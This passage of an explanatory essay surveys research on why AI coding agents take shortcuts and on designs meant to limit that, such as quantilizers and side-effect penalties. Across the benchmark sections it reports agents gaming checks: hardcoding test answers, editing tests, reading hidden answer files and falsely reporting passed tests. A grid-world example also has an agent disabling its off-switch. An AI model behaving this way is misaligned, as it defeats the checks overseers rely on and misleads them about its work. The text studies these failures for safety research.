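Models can also fail at hard problems without cheating much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 problems from the hard section of a programming benchmark and let them see and edit the tests. The tests for nine of the problems were unfair because they rejected some correct answers or contained mistakes. The table compares three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

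| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair tests: honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Fair tests: wrote in the test answers or changed the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Unfair tests: wrote in the test answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

On problems with fair tests, honest failures were at least 16 times as common as clear cheating. The agents cheated much more on problems with unfair tests, some of which were almost impossible to pass honestly. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large.

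The result for Claude Code depends on what counts as a shortcut. In another 20.7% of the problems with fair tests, it wrote a partial solution, such as a program that solved small cases properly and gave a fixed answer for large ones. Most of these programs failed the visible tests. The agents also had only ten minutes per problem, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that they might have cheated more with enough time to realise they were stuck.

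Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in cheating over time across the models they tested, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. A fixed set of problems becomes easier as models improve, so newer models may instead cheat on harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't include.

### When no honest solution exists

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed honest solutions altogether. They changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, then told the agents to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. Any program that passed was therefore a shortcut. They measured whether agents passed at all when they should have stopped and reported the problem.

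GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software bugs when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%, although the puzzles came from a benchmark's hard section.

Within the software tasks, however, agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it. This fits the Wordle experiment with the hidden answer. None of these tasks had an honest solution, so extra difficulty couldn't make honest solutions rarer, but it could make shortcuts harder to find.

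Developers run similar tests and publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates on impossible tasks:

| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
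| Operating a computer, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer, prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row, but it still took shortcuts on more than a third of the coding problems when the prompt didn't discourage them. The tasks had no honest solution, so these rates would greatly overstate how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

### Long programs and capable models

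A task can also be hard because it is long. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a data-file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. *SpecBench* measured the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

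The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program length, but the worst gaps grew as programs got longer. For every tenfold increase in length, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some short programs had large gaps.

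Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend more to the number of ways parts have to work together than to the difficulty of any single part. In one database program, every feature passed its own test, but the program passed only 35% of the hidden tests because the features didn't share information. Failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits. The gap therefore measures how many shortcuts the visible tests let through, including accidental ones, and is much weaker evidence about whether agents look for loopholes when they are stuck.

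More capable models had smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests. Zhong and colleagues found roughly the opposite on impossible tasks, where stronger models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Both findings make sense if more capable models are better at finding both honest solutions and shortcuts, since an impossible task has only shortcuts to find.

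### When the shortcut appears

The timing claim needs evidence from inside each run. Roth and colleagues ran three models 20 times each. In each run, the model played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. (Qwen and Kimi didn't hack in this setting.) The models often won and lost several games before they first read the answer file. After that, they almost always read it in later games.

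This looks like a fallback, but a late first hack could also come from an agent that is equally willing to hack throughout and takes time to find the file. The repetition also has a simple explanation, since a model that remembers where the answer is can reach it in one step. In one run, Gemini considered reusing a file it had decrypted in the previous game. A model can therefore consider a shortcut late the first time and start with it afterwards.

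One of the Wordle examples published by Roth and colleagues fits the first-proposal reading better. Before making its first guess, the model read the rules and the source code, noticed the bug and looked for the answer file. It had read that it would get only two guesses, so it may have judged the game too hard and considered the shortcut earlier. In that case, the difficulty it expected changed the order in which it considered plans, before any honest attempt had failed.

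*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks and examined 314 runs that contained reward hacking. On a scale from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end, the median first attempt came at 0.60 and the median first success at 0.76, after the agents had done legitimate work. This is evidence against the simplest form of the timing claim. But the agents began looking for weaknesses early, so some may have had a shortcut in mind well before they tried it. The sample also mixes spontaneous hacks with ones that researchers had provoked.

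Gui likewise reports that models typically began honestly and started searching for the answer once they stalled, which supports the fallback reading. In one of Gui's two detailed examples, however, the honest solution was at least partly a fallback from the shortcut. GLM-5.3 Flash, which had to fix a video decoder, remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that and its other searches failed, it worked out the fix from the code.

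Gabor and colleagues also saw Claude Code write test answers into its program on three problems with fair tests, and in many such cases it then tried to solve the problem properly. Three problems are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that shortcuts sometimes come first. Wu and Tang's models also tried to cheat before they worked honestly, but over the course of training rather than within a single run.

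In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents submit again after a rejection raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%, so most cheating didn't depend on a rejected submission. This is limited evidence that cheating was the agents' first proposal, because they could run the tests themselves and see failures before submitting. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. For these two models, cheating seems to have been mostly a substitute for giving up, which fits the reading that agents cheat as a fallback. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

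In one *SpecBench* run, a real solution came before a shortcut. The task was to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version just stored the expected results of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones, and the search program chose it for its higher score on the visible tests. A satisficer with a threshold of 50% on the visible tests would have stopped at the real compiler, while a threshold of 90% would have ruled that version out and allowed the later one.

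### A signal that the task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for signs of a fallback inside the model. They had three models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. For each model, they took the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story as a signal of how badly a task was going. The signal rose with the number of times they told a model its fix had failed, and levelled off at around ten.

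They tracked the signal in Qwen3.6-27B on impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, comparing 48 runs that cheated with 48 that didn't. Over the ten turns before a run first changed the tests, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's internal activity. In the runs that didn't cheat, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The signal levels in the two groups diverged about five turns before the cheating began. Once a run had cheated, its signal fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks, while the signal stayed high in runs that kept failing without cheating.

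No particular level of the signal triggered cheating, since in 73% of the honest runs it at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative. In 77% of random pairings of a cheating run with an honest one, the signal rose more in the cheating run.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then changed the signal while Qwen worked. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, a moderate reduction cut the rate to 39%. Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but it submitted honest fixes for longer. On another task, strengthening the signal raised the rate from 41% to 87%, and Qwen abandoned honest fixes sooner. This is the best evidence in these studies that cheating is a fallback, because the intervention changed how soon Qwen gave up on honest work. But the changes to the signal were about ten times as large as its natural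 rise before a hack, so the natural signal probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

A larger reduction stopped the cheating altogether, but it did so by making Qwen lose track of whether its plans passed the tests, which removed the reason for a shortcut. In 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when they had failed.

The other two models fit the fallback reading less well:

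- In Gemma-4-31B, the signal also rose before cheating on impossible tasks, though less clearly. In a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, most runs that cheated did so after at most one rejection. The signal didn't build up beforehand, and changing it had no effect on cheating. This looks more like a first proposal. The instructions were ambiguous, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it regarded copying as wrong.
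- In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not they cheated. On programming problems with a forbidden source of answers, a reduction lowered the cheating rate from 18.7% to 4.0%, but an increase didn't raise it. Failure may have contributed to the cheating, but it didn't distinguish the runs that cheated from those that failed honestly.

### Data that would separate the two readings

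To tell whether a shortcut was a first proposal or a fallback, researchers would need to record how many honest attempts failed before the agent first tried a shortcut in each run, and include the runs in which it never tried one. They could then take, for example, all the runs with three failures and no shortcut so far, and calculate the share in which the agent tried a shortcut next. This share would be 10% after any number of failures for the steady agent in the earlier table, but would jump from 1% to 18% after the fifth failure for the fallback agent.

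Differences between runs can hide such a jump. If some runs are much more prone to cheating than others, those runs leave the honest group early, and the share falls even though no individual run has become less likely to cheat. A rising share would therefore be strong evidence for a fallback, but a flat or falling one wouldn't rule it out.

Hard tasks also produce more failures, so comparing tasks can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of failure. An experimenter could copy the same half-finished run many times and change only the number of failed tests in its history, to zero, three or ten. If the agent cheats equally often in all the copies, its past failures aren't the cause. To test whether expecting difficulty has an effect, the experimenter could keep the task the same and tell some agents at the start that it is very hard.

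Agents also take time to discover loopholes, which can make a first proposal look like a fallback. Telling some agents about the loophole in advance would remove this delay. If an agent knows about the loophole from the start but exploits it only after several honest attempts have failed, it is using the loophole as a fallback.

Even these experiments would mostly record what agents do, and an agent may think of a shortcut early but reject it. In one Wordle run, Gemini noticed the bug and decided that using it would break the rules, but went on looking for where the game stored the secret word. Repeated failure might make an agent less strict about which ideas it accepts without changing the order in which it thinks of them, much as Simon thought people lower their standards when they struggle. Researchers could distinguish the two changes only by looking for shortcuts that agents considered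 and rejected, which is possible only when the agents write them down.

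## Choosing the order on purpose

Training produced the order in which these agents came to consider shortcuts, without anyone choosing it. A designer could instead pick an order with safety in mind, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

### Mildest plans first

The most direct proposal is the order that Vaniver described in the comments on *Defining a limited satisficer*, in which the agent considers the curtains long before the satellite. To make this order precise, the designer gives every plan x a number n(x) that measures its effort and side effects combined, and the agent considers plans in increasing order of n.

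The first plan to pass then has the lowest n of all the passing plans, because any passing plan with a lower n would have come earlier and ended the search. The agent therefore solves the problem

minimise n(x), subject to u(x) ≥ u₀,

without ever comparing two passing plans.

To consider plans in strict order of n, the program would have to know n for plans it hasn't generated yet, or generate them all and sort them. Generating them all would give up the saving in computation that makes satisficing attractive. Vaniver suggested a looser version in which n generally rises, but not always. If each plan is sure to come before any plan with more than three times its n, the agent's choice has at most three times the lowest n of any passing plan, because a passing plan with less than a third of the choice's n would have come first.

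The protection is only as good as n. If n mostly measured effort, the hospital robot would still leave by the fire door, because that route takes three steps and the corridor takes twelve.

### Measuring side effects

Klassen and colleagues could protect the beaver only because they had put it in the planner's model. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method that doesn't need a list of things to protect. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them.

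Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action a in situation s and then did its best on that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where the sum runs over the extra goals. The agent divides this by the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a constant λ, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward.

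Suppose the hospital robot's extra goals are fetching linen, visiting the kitchen and recharging. If it waits, its expected scores on these goals are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If it opens the fire door, the evacuation gets in its way and the scores become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The penalty is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2, or 60% of the 2.0 total for waiting. Setting off down the corridor might change the scores by a total of only 0.04, or 2%. None of the extra goals involves the alarm, although the robot has to predict that an evacuation would block its path.

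Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a square without, for example, getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. Five randomly chosen extra goals were enough. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoided being switched off would become better at pursuing almost any goal.

A penalty for side effects can lead a robot to undo its own work, depending on what the penalty compares the world with. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from disposal. If the penalty compares the world with how it would have been had the robot never acted, the vase counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. The robot can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by throwing the vase away. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned that agents might restore the default outcome in this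 way.

Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason to throw away the vase, but it can miss delayed effects. In another of their grid worlds, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. With a single extra goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, staying on forever is worth 250. Disabling the switch now keeps all 250, and waiting one step before disabling it keeps 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with actually shutting down. The simplest version of the agent failed this test. Looking several steps ahead fixes the problem, but requires the agent to have a good model of the future.

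*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a similar penalty to language-model agents in a text adventure game. The penalty cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agents earned about the same reward as without it.

A cruder measure, available in office software, is to count the changes the user didn't authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the same combination "harmful success" in coding agents. Most of the successful runs with unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked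 first. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%.

Telling a model to confirm before it acts puts a harmless step, asking the user, first in the order. In a trial with three models on 115 of the tasks, such instructions cut unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but the models also met the goal 13–17 percentage points less often. Counting unauthorised changes gives a stray internal comment the same weight as a leaked email, so the count would be a poor choice of n for tasks where some side effects are much worse than others.

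### Drawing plans from a trusted source

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to measure side effects. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a formal version of satisficing. Taylor's agent, a *quantilizer*, starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans a human might choose, weighted by how likely the human is to choose them. It sorts the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and draws one of those at random, using the original weights. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan the human might choose.

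A program can do this by drawing plans from the trusted distribution until one scores in the top fraction q. A quantilizer is therefore a satisficer that draws its proposals from a trusted source and sets its threshold so that a fraction q of them pass.

The limit on harm follows in two steps:

1. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total trusted probability of q. Drawing only from them multiplies the probability of each by 1/q, while the discarded plans fall to zero. If D(a) is the trusted probability of plan a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan.
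2. If plan a does harm c(a), which is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is Σ Q(a)c(a). By the first step, this is at most (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a), or 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as picking plans at random from the trusted distribution. If human traders would choose a market-crashing plan once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would choose one at most once in 10,000, while a maximiser could choose one every time. The quantilizer reaches that limit only if every such plan scores in the top 1%.

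Nobody has to know what c is, or even what kinds of harm are possible. But the second step fails if hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms. Suppose half of the trusted plans have a hidden loss of £1 million and the other half have a hidden gain of the same size. The average harm is zero, yet the quantilizer might keep only the losing half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a guarantee is still possible if the hidden benefits have a known ceiling, but not if they are unlimited. Where the guarantee does hold, a designer who caps how much likelier any plan may become can't get a higher expected score under that cap than by quantilizing, according to *When to use quantilization*.

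The same arithmetic applies to any agent that samples plans until one passes. If a fraction p of its draws pass, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, and the expected harm of its first passing plan is at most 1/p times that of a single draw. At the large school, a pass took 91 draws on average, so the expected harm of the plan that passed could be up to 91 times that of a single draft.

### When good plans are rare

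Quantilizers offer much less protection on hard tasks. If a fraction g of the trusted plans are good, good plans make up at most g/q of those the quantilizer draws from. For an even chance of drawing a good one, q can be at most 2g. The table shows how this limit affects the guarantee when one trusted plan in a million is catastrophic.

| Share of trusted plans that are good | Largest q for an even chance of a good plan | Limit on the chance of catastrophe |
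|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 1 in 2 |

The guarantee in the last row is almost worthless. People would hardly ever come up with a working plan for Bensinger's brain emulation, so a quantilizer would need a tiny q to find one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The random pick is probably safe, but someone who searched as hard as possible for the best-looking apple might end up choosing only among bad ones. As a designer lowers q, performance will often improve while the risk grows unnoticed, "until (possibly sudden) failure".

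Quantilizing a series of decisions one at a time is also a problem. An agent that quantilizes a whole ten-step plan with q = 0.1 makes a harmful plan at most ten times as likely. If it quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, and a harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

Armstrong feared that a satisficer would hand its work to a maximiser, and MIRI and *Embedded Agency* differ on whether a quantilizer would too. MIRI argues that it won't if such delegation would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both can be right, because MIRI's argument depends on people rarely building maximisers, and the trusted distribution may include programmers who do.

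Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards, and a program that maximised the score made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers in all three games. They also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game (with q = 0.01), but somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. That guarantee limits the damage from a flawed score but doesn't ensure that using the score improves on imitation.

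### Quantilizers made from language models

A language model can supply the trusted distribution, because it learns to imitate human writing and sampling from it takes little compute. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that best-of-N sampling is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. The program can only return a plan that it drew, and the probability that a given plan appears among N draws is at most N times its probability of appearing in a single draw. Best-of-100 sampling therefore does at most 100 times the expected harm of one draw, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

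The limit is relative to the model, so it is useful only if the model can be trusted. Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models almost never cheated before reinforcement learning, but some cheated nearly all the time after it began. A developer who wanted a trusted distribution would have to sample from a version of the model from before any such training. An author writing for Forethought, a research organisation, described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

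Some recent methods are designed to keep best-of-N close to the model's usual behaviour. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that scores may be accurate for typical answers but wrong for the unusual ones that appear when N is large. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that is atypical for the model. On a hard task, this could also penalise an unusual but correct answer.

Another approach is to correct the score itself. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies which outputs experts should label to correct an automatic judge that overrates a few rare outputs. A sample of the model's own outputs can easily miss the rare ones. If an overrated output comes up once in 10,000 draws, 100 labelled samples have about a 1% chance of including it, while a best-of-10,000 search has a 63% chance of finding it. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling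 users what they want to hear), correcting the judge on the model's own samples did not stop the reward hacking. Reward hacking decreased when the samples also covered the models that further training might produce.

### Aiming at a target

A satisficer accepts any score above its threshold, so it may still take the highest-scoring plan available. The agents in SatisfIA, a project by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, instead aim for the expected total of some quantity to equal a target, called an *aspiration*, or to fall within a range.

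The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. If its model of the world is accurate and the target lies between the two, it can always meet the target on average. One careless way to do this is to choose at random between the extremes. For example, an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature, could randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature came out right.

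SatisfIA's algorithm avoids this by looking for moderate actions at each step. It picks one action that would put the expected total at or below the target and another that would put it at or above the target. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target, and sets a new target for the next step.

The project illustrates this with a shopping trip. An agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time two times in three. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. If the target is four apples, at least two plans meet it:

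| Plan | Apples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, then buy one pack with probability 2/3 or two with probability 1/3 | 3 or 6 | 4 |
| Take public transport and buy two packs on arrival | 6 two times in three, otherwise none | 4 |

An agent trying to get as many apples as possible would usually have one best plan, but many plans can meet a target. The designer can add safety criteria for choosing among them, such as low impact on the world or results that vary little. The preference for consistent results favours walking. These criteria then decide which acceptable plan the agent carries out, whereas an ordinary satisficer's choice would depend on the order in which plans were proposed.

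Safety therefore depends mostly on the safety criteria. A target rules out plans that produce far too many apples on average, but not a plan to steal exactly four. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of the world, and the SatisfIA project aims for a decision rule that is written by hand, not learned. This excludes agents, such as language models, whose decisions come directly from a single large neural network.

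### Searching for the highest grade

The remaining proposals change which plans the agent generates. Alex Turner, who helped design the side-effect penalty, has argued that an AI should not search every possible plan for the one with the highest grade, no matter how good the grader is.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. One child comes to care about working hard and behaving well, while another cares only about doing whatever the mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first the two act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym, so the second child starts spending time there. If that child became clever enough, it might find a speech that persuaded the mother to give anything top marks, but the first child has no reason to look for such a speech.

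The more plans an agent compares, the more strongly it selects for plans the grader overrates, as Dalal and colleagues' formula showed for random errors. Turner thinks people avoid the worst of this because they consider few options. Someone in a bad mood who chooses among three research projects may pick the wrong one, but the choice is unlikely to be disastrous. A search over every plan, however, will find the grader's worst mistake.

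For example, if a language model writes five essays in praise of a company and a program keeps the one a grader scores as most flattering, the result will probably be readable. If the program used the same grader to search all possible texts, it might return the word "good" 600 times.

Turner doubts that satisficing solves the problem, because a random plan with a high enough grade might still involve building a dangerous AI. Turner prefers an agent that thinks about how it searches. Such an agent could predict that looking for the most persuasive plan would turn up misleading ones, and so avoid that search. Some readers objected that people also choose plans by grading them, and that it may be impossible to build a capable AI that doesn't. Both sides could accept that an agent with a flawed grader is safer if it generates few plans that exploit the flaws.

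### Changing the goal but not the proposals

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, by John Wentworth, proposes a different way to use an AI's search. A trained network might contain a general search process that can pursue many goals. If researchers could find that process and the network's internal concept of what people want, they could point the search at that concept. Wentworth called this retargeting the search.

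Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that searching is slow compared with following rules of thumb, and that training favours whatever is efficient. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and the outcome would depend mostly on how it came up with those plans. If the agent compares only ten plans, a new goal can only change which of the ten it picks, so it will still take a shortcut if all ten are shortcuts.

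Shah gave the example of A\*, whose estimate of the remaining distance, h, depends on the goal. If the hospital told its robot to go to the pharmacy but left h as the distance to the laboratory, the robot would still explore the routes towards the laboratory first. Wentworth replied that a program can work out a new h for any goal by ignoring some of the obstacles. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate between any two points. Shah accepted that a network could be built this way, but still expected real ones to rely mostly on habits suited to their training, with search in a minor role.

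The disagreement is about how trained networks work inside, and evidence from other software can't settle it. Prophet's learned ranking of patches shows, though, that better proposals can help a great deal even when the goal and the test stay the same. Wentworth's plan would change the goal without directly changing the proposals, which should work well only if the network's proposals adapt to the new goal.

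### Blocking one shortcut at a time

A developer who discovers a shortcut will often just forbid it. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explains why this may not be enough. In his example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI switches to cocaine. They forbid a list of drugs, and it sets out to invent one that isn't on the list. Each time, the AI picks the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the new plan may be just as dangerous.

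For a satisficer with a fixed order, forbidding a plan simply moves the agent on to the next one that passes. For an agent that samples its plans, the effect depends on what else it tends to propose. Suppose a model writes three different shortcuts with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 1%, and an intended solution with a probability of 1%:

| Shortcuts forbidden | Chance that the first pass is a shortcut | Average number of draws |
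|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10 |
| The most common | 80% | 20 |
| The two most common | 50% | 50 |

Forbidding the most common shortcut removes more than half of the shortcuts the model writes, but the chance that it ends up with a shortcut falls only from 90% to 80%. If the model writes a close variant as often as it used to write the forbidden plan, the chance doesn't fall.

According to Arbital, the problem arises only if the search is looking for anything that achieves the goal, there are too many similar plans for people to list, and people can't state exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer can check every square. Sometimes the next plan is the right one, as when GLM-5.3 Flash couldn't download the fix for Gui's video decoder.

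In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal with a list of exceptions is hopeless, but doubted that sensible people would build a system that way. Yudkowsky expected advanced agents to search a large space for the best option in some way, which would cause the same problem. Arbital's alternative is to list what the AI may do instead of what it may not. Chess programs already work this way, but a list of permitted actions for curing cancer would be much harder to write.

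### Larger search budgets

More computing power can weaken each of these protections. If an agent considers 1,000 mild plans before any drastic one and all the mild plans fail, it returns nothing on a budget of 1,000 tests. With a slightly larger budget, it can return the first drastic plan that passes. In best-of-N sampling, drawing ten times as many samples raises the limit on expected harm tenfold. A quantilizer with more computing power can use a smaller q, which also raises the limit on expected harm.

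A designer can set a maximum n as well as an order, so that the agent gives up when only drastic plans remain. Armstrong's informal satisficer would likewise leave its goal unmet if the only ways to reach it disturbed the world. But an agent limited this way will refuse some hard tasks that people would have wanted done.

A maximum doesn't help with plans whose side effects the measure misses. Ranking plans by n makes n another grader, with the weakness that Turner described. If a search generates 10,000 drastic plans and the measure misses the side effects of one in 1,000, about ten drastic plans will be ranked near the front, among the mild ones. A search that generated 100 times as many would put about 1,000 there. On an easy task, a mild plan will probably pass before the agent reaches any of them. On a hard task, where the mild plans fail, the misranked drastic plans may be the first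 to pass.
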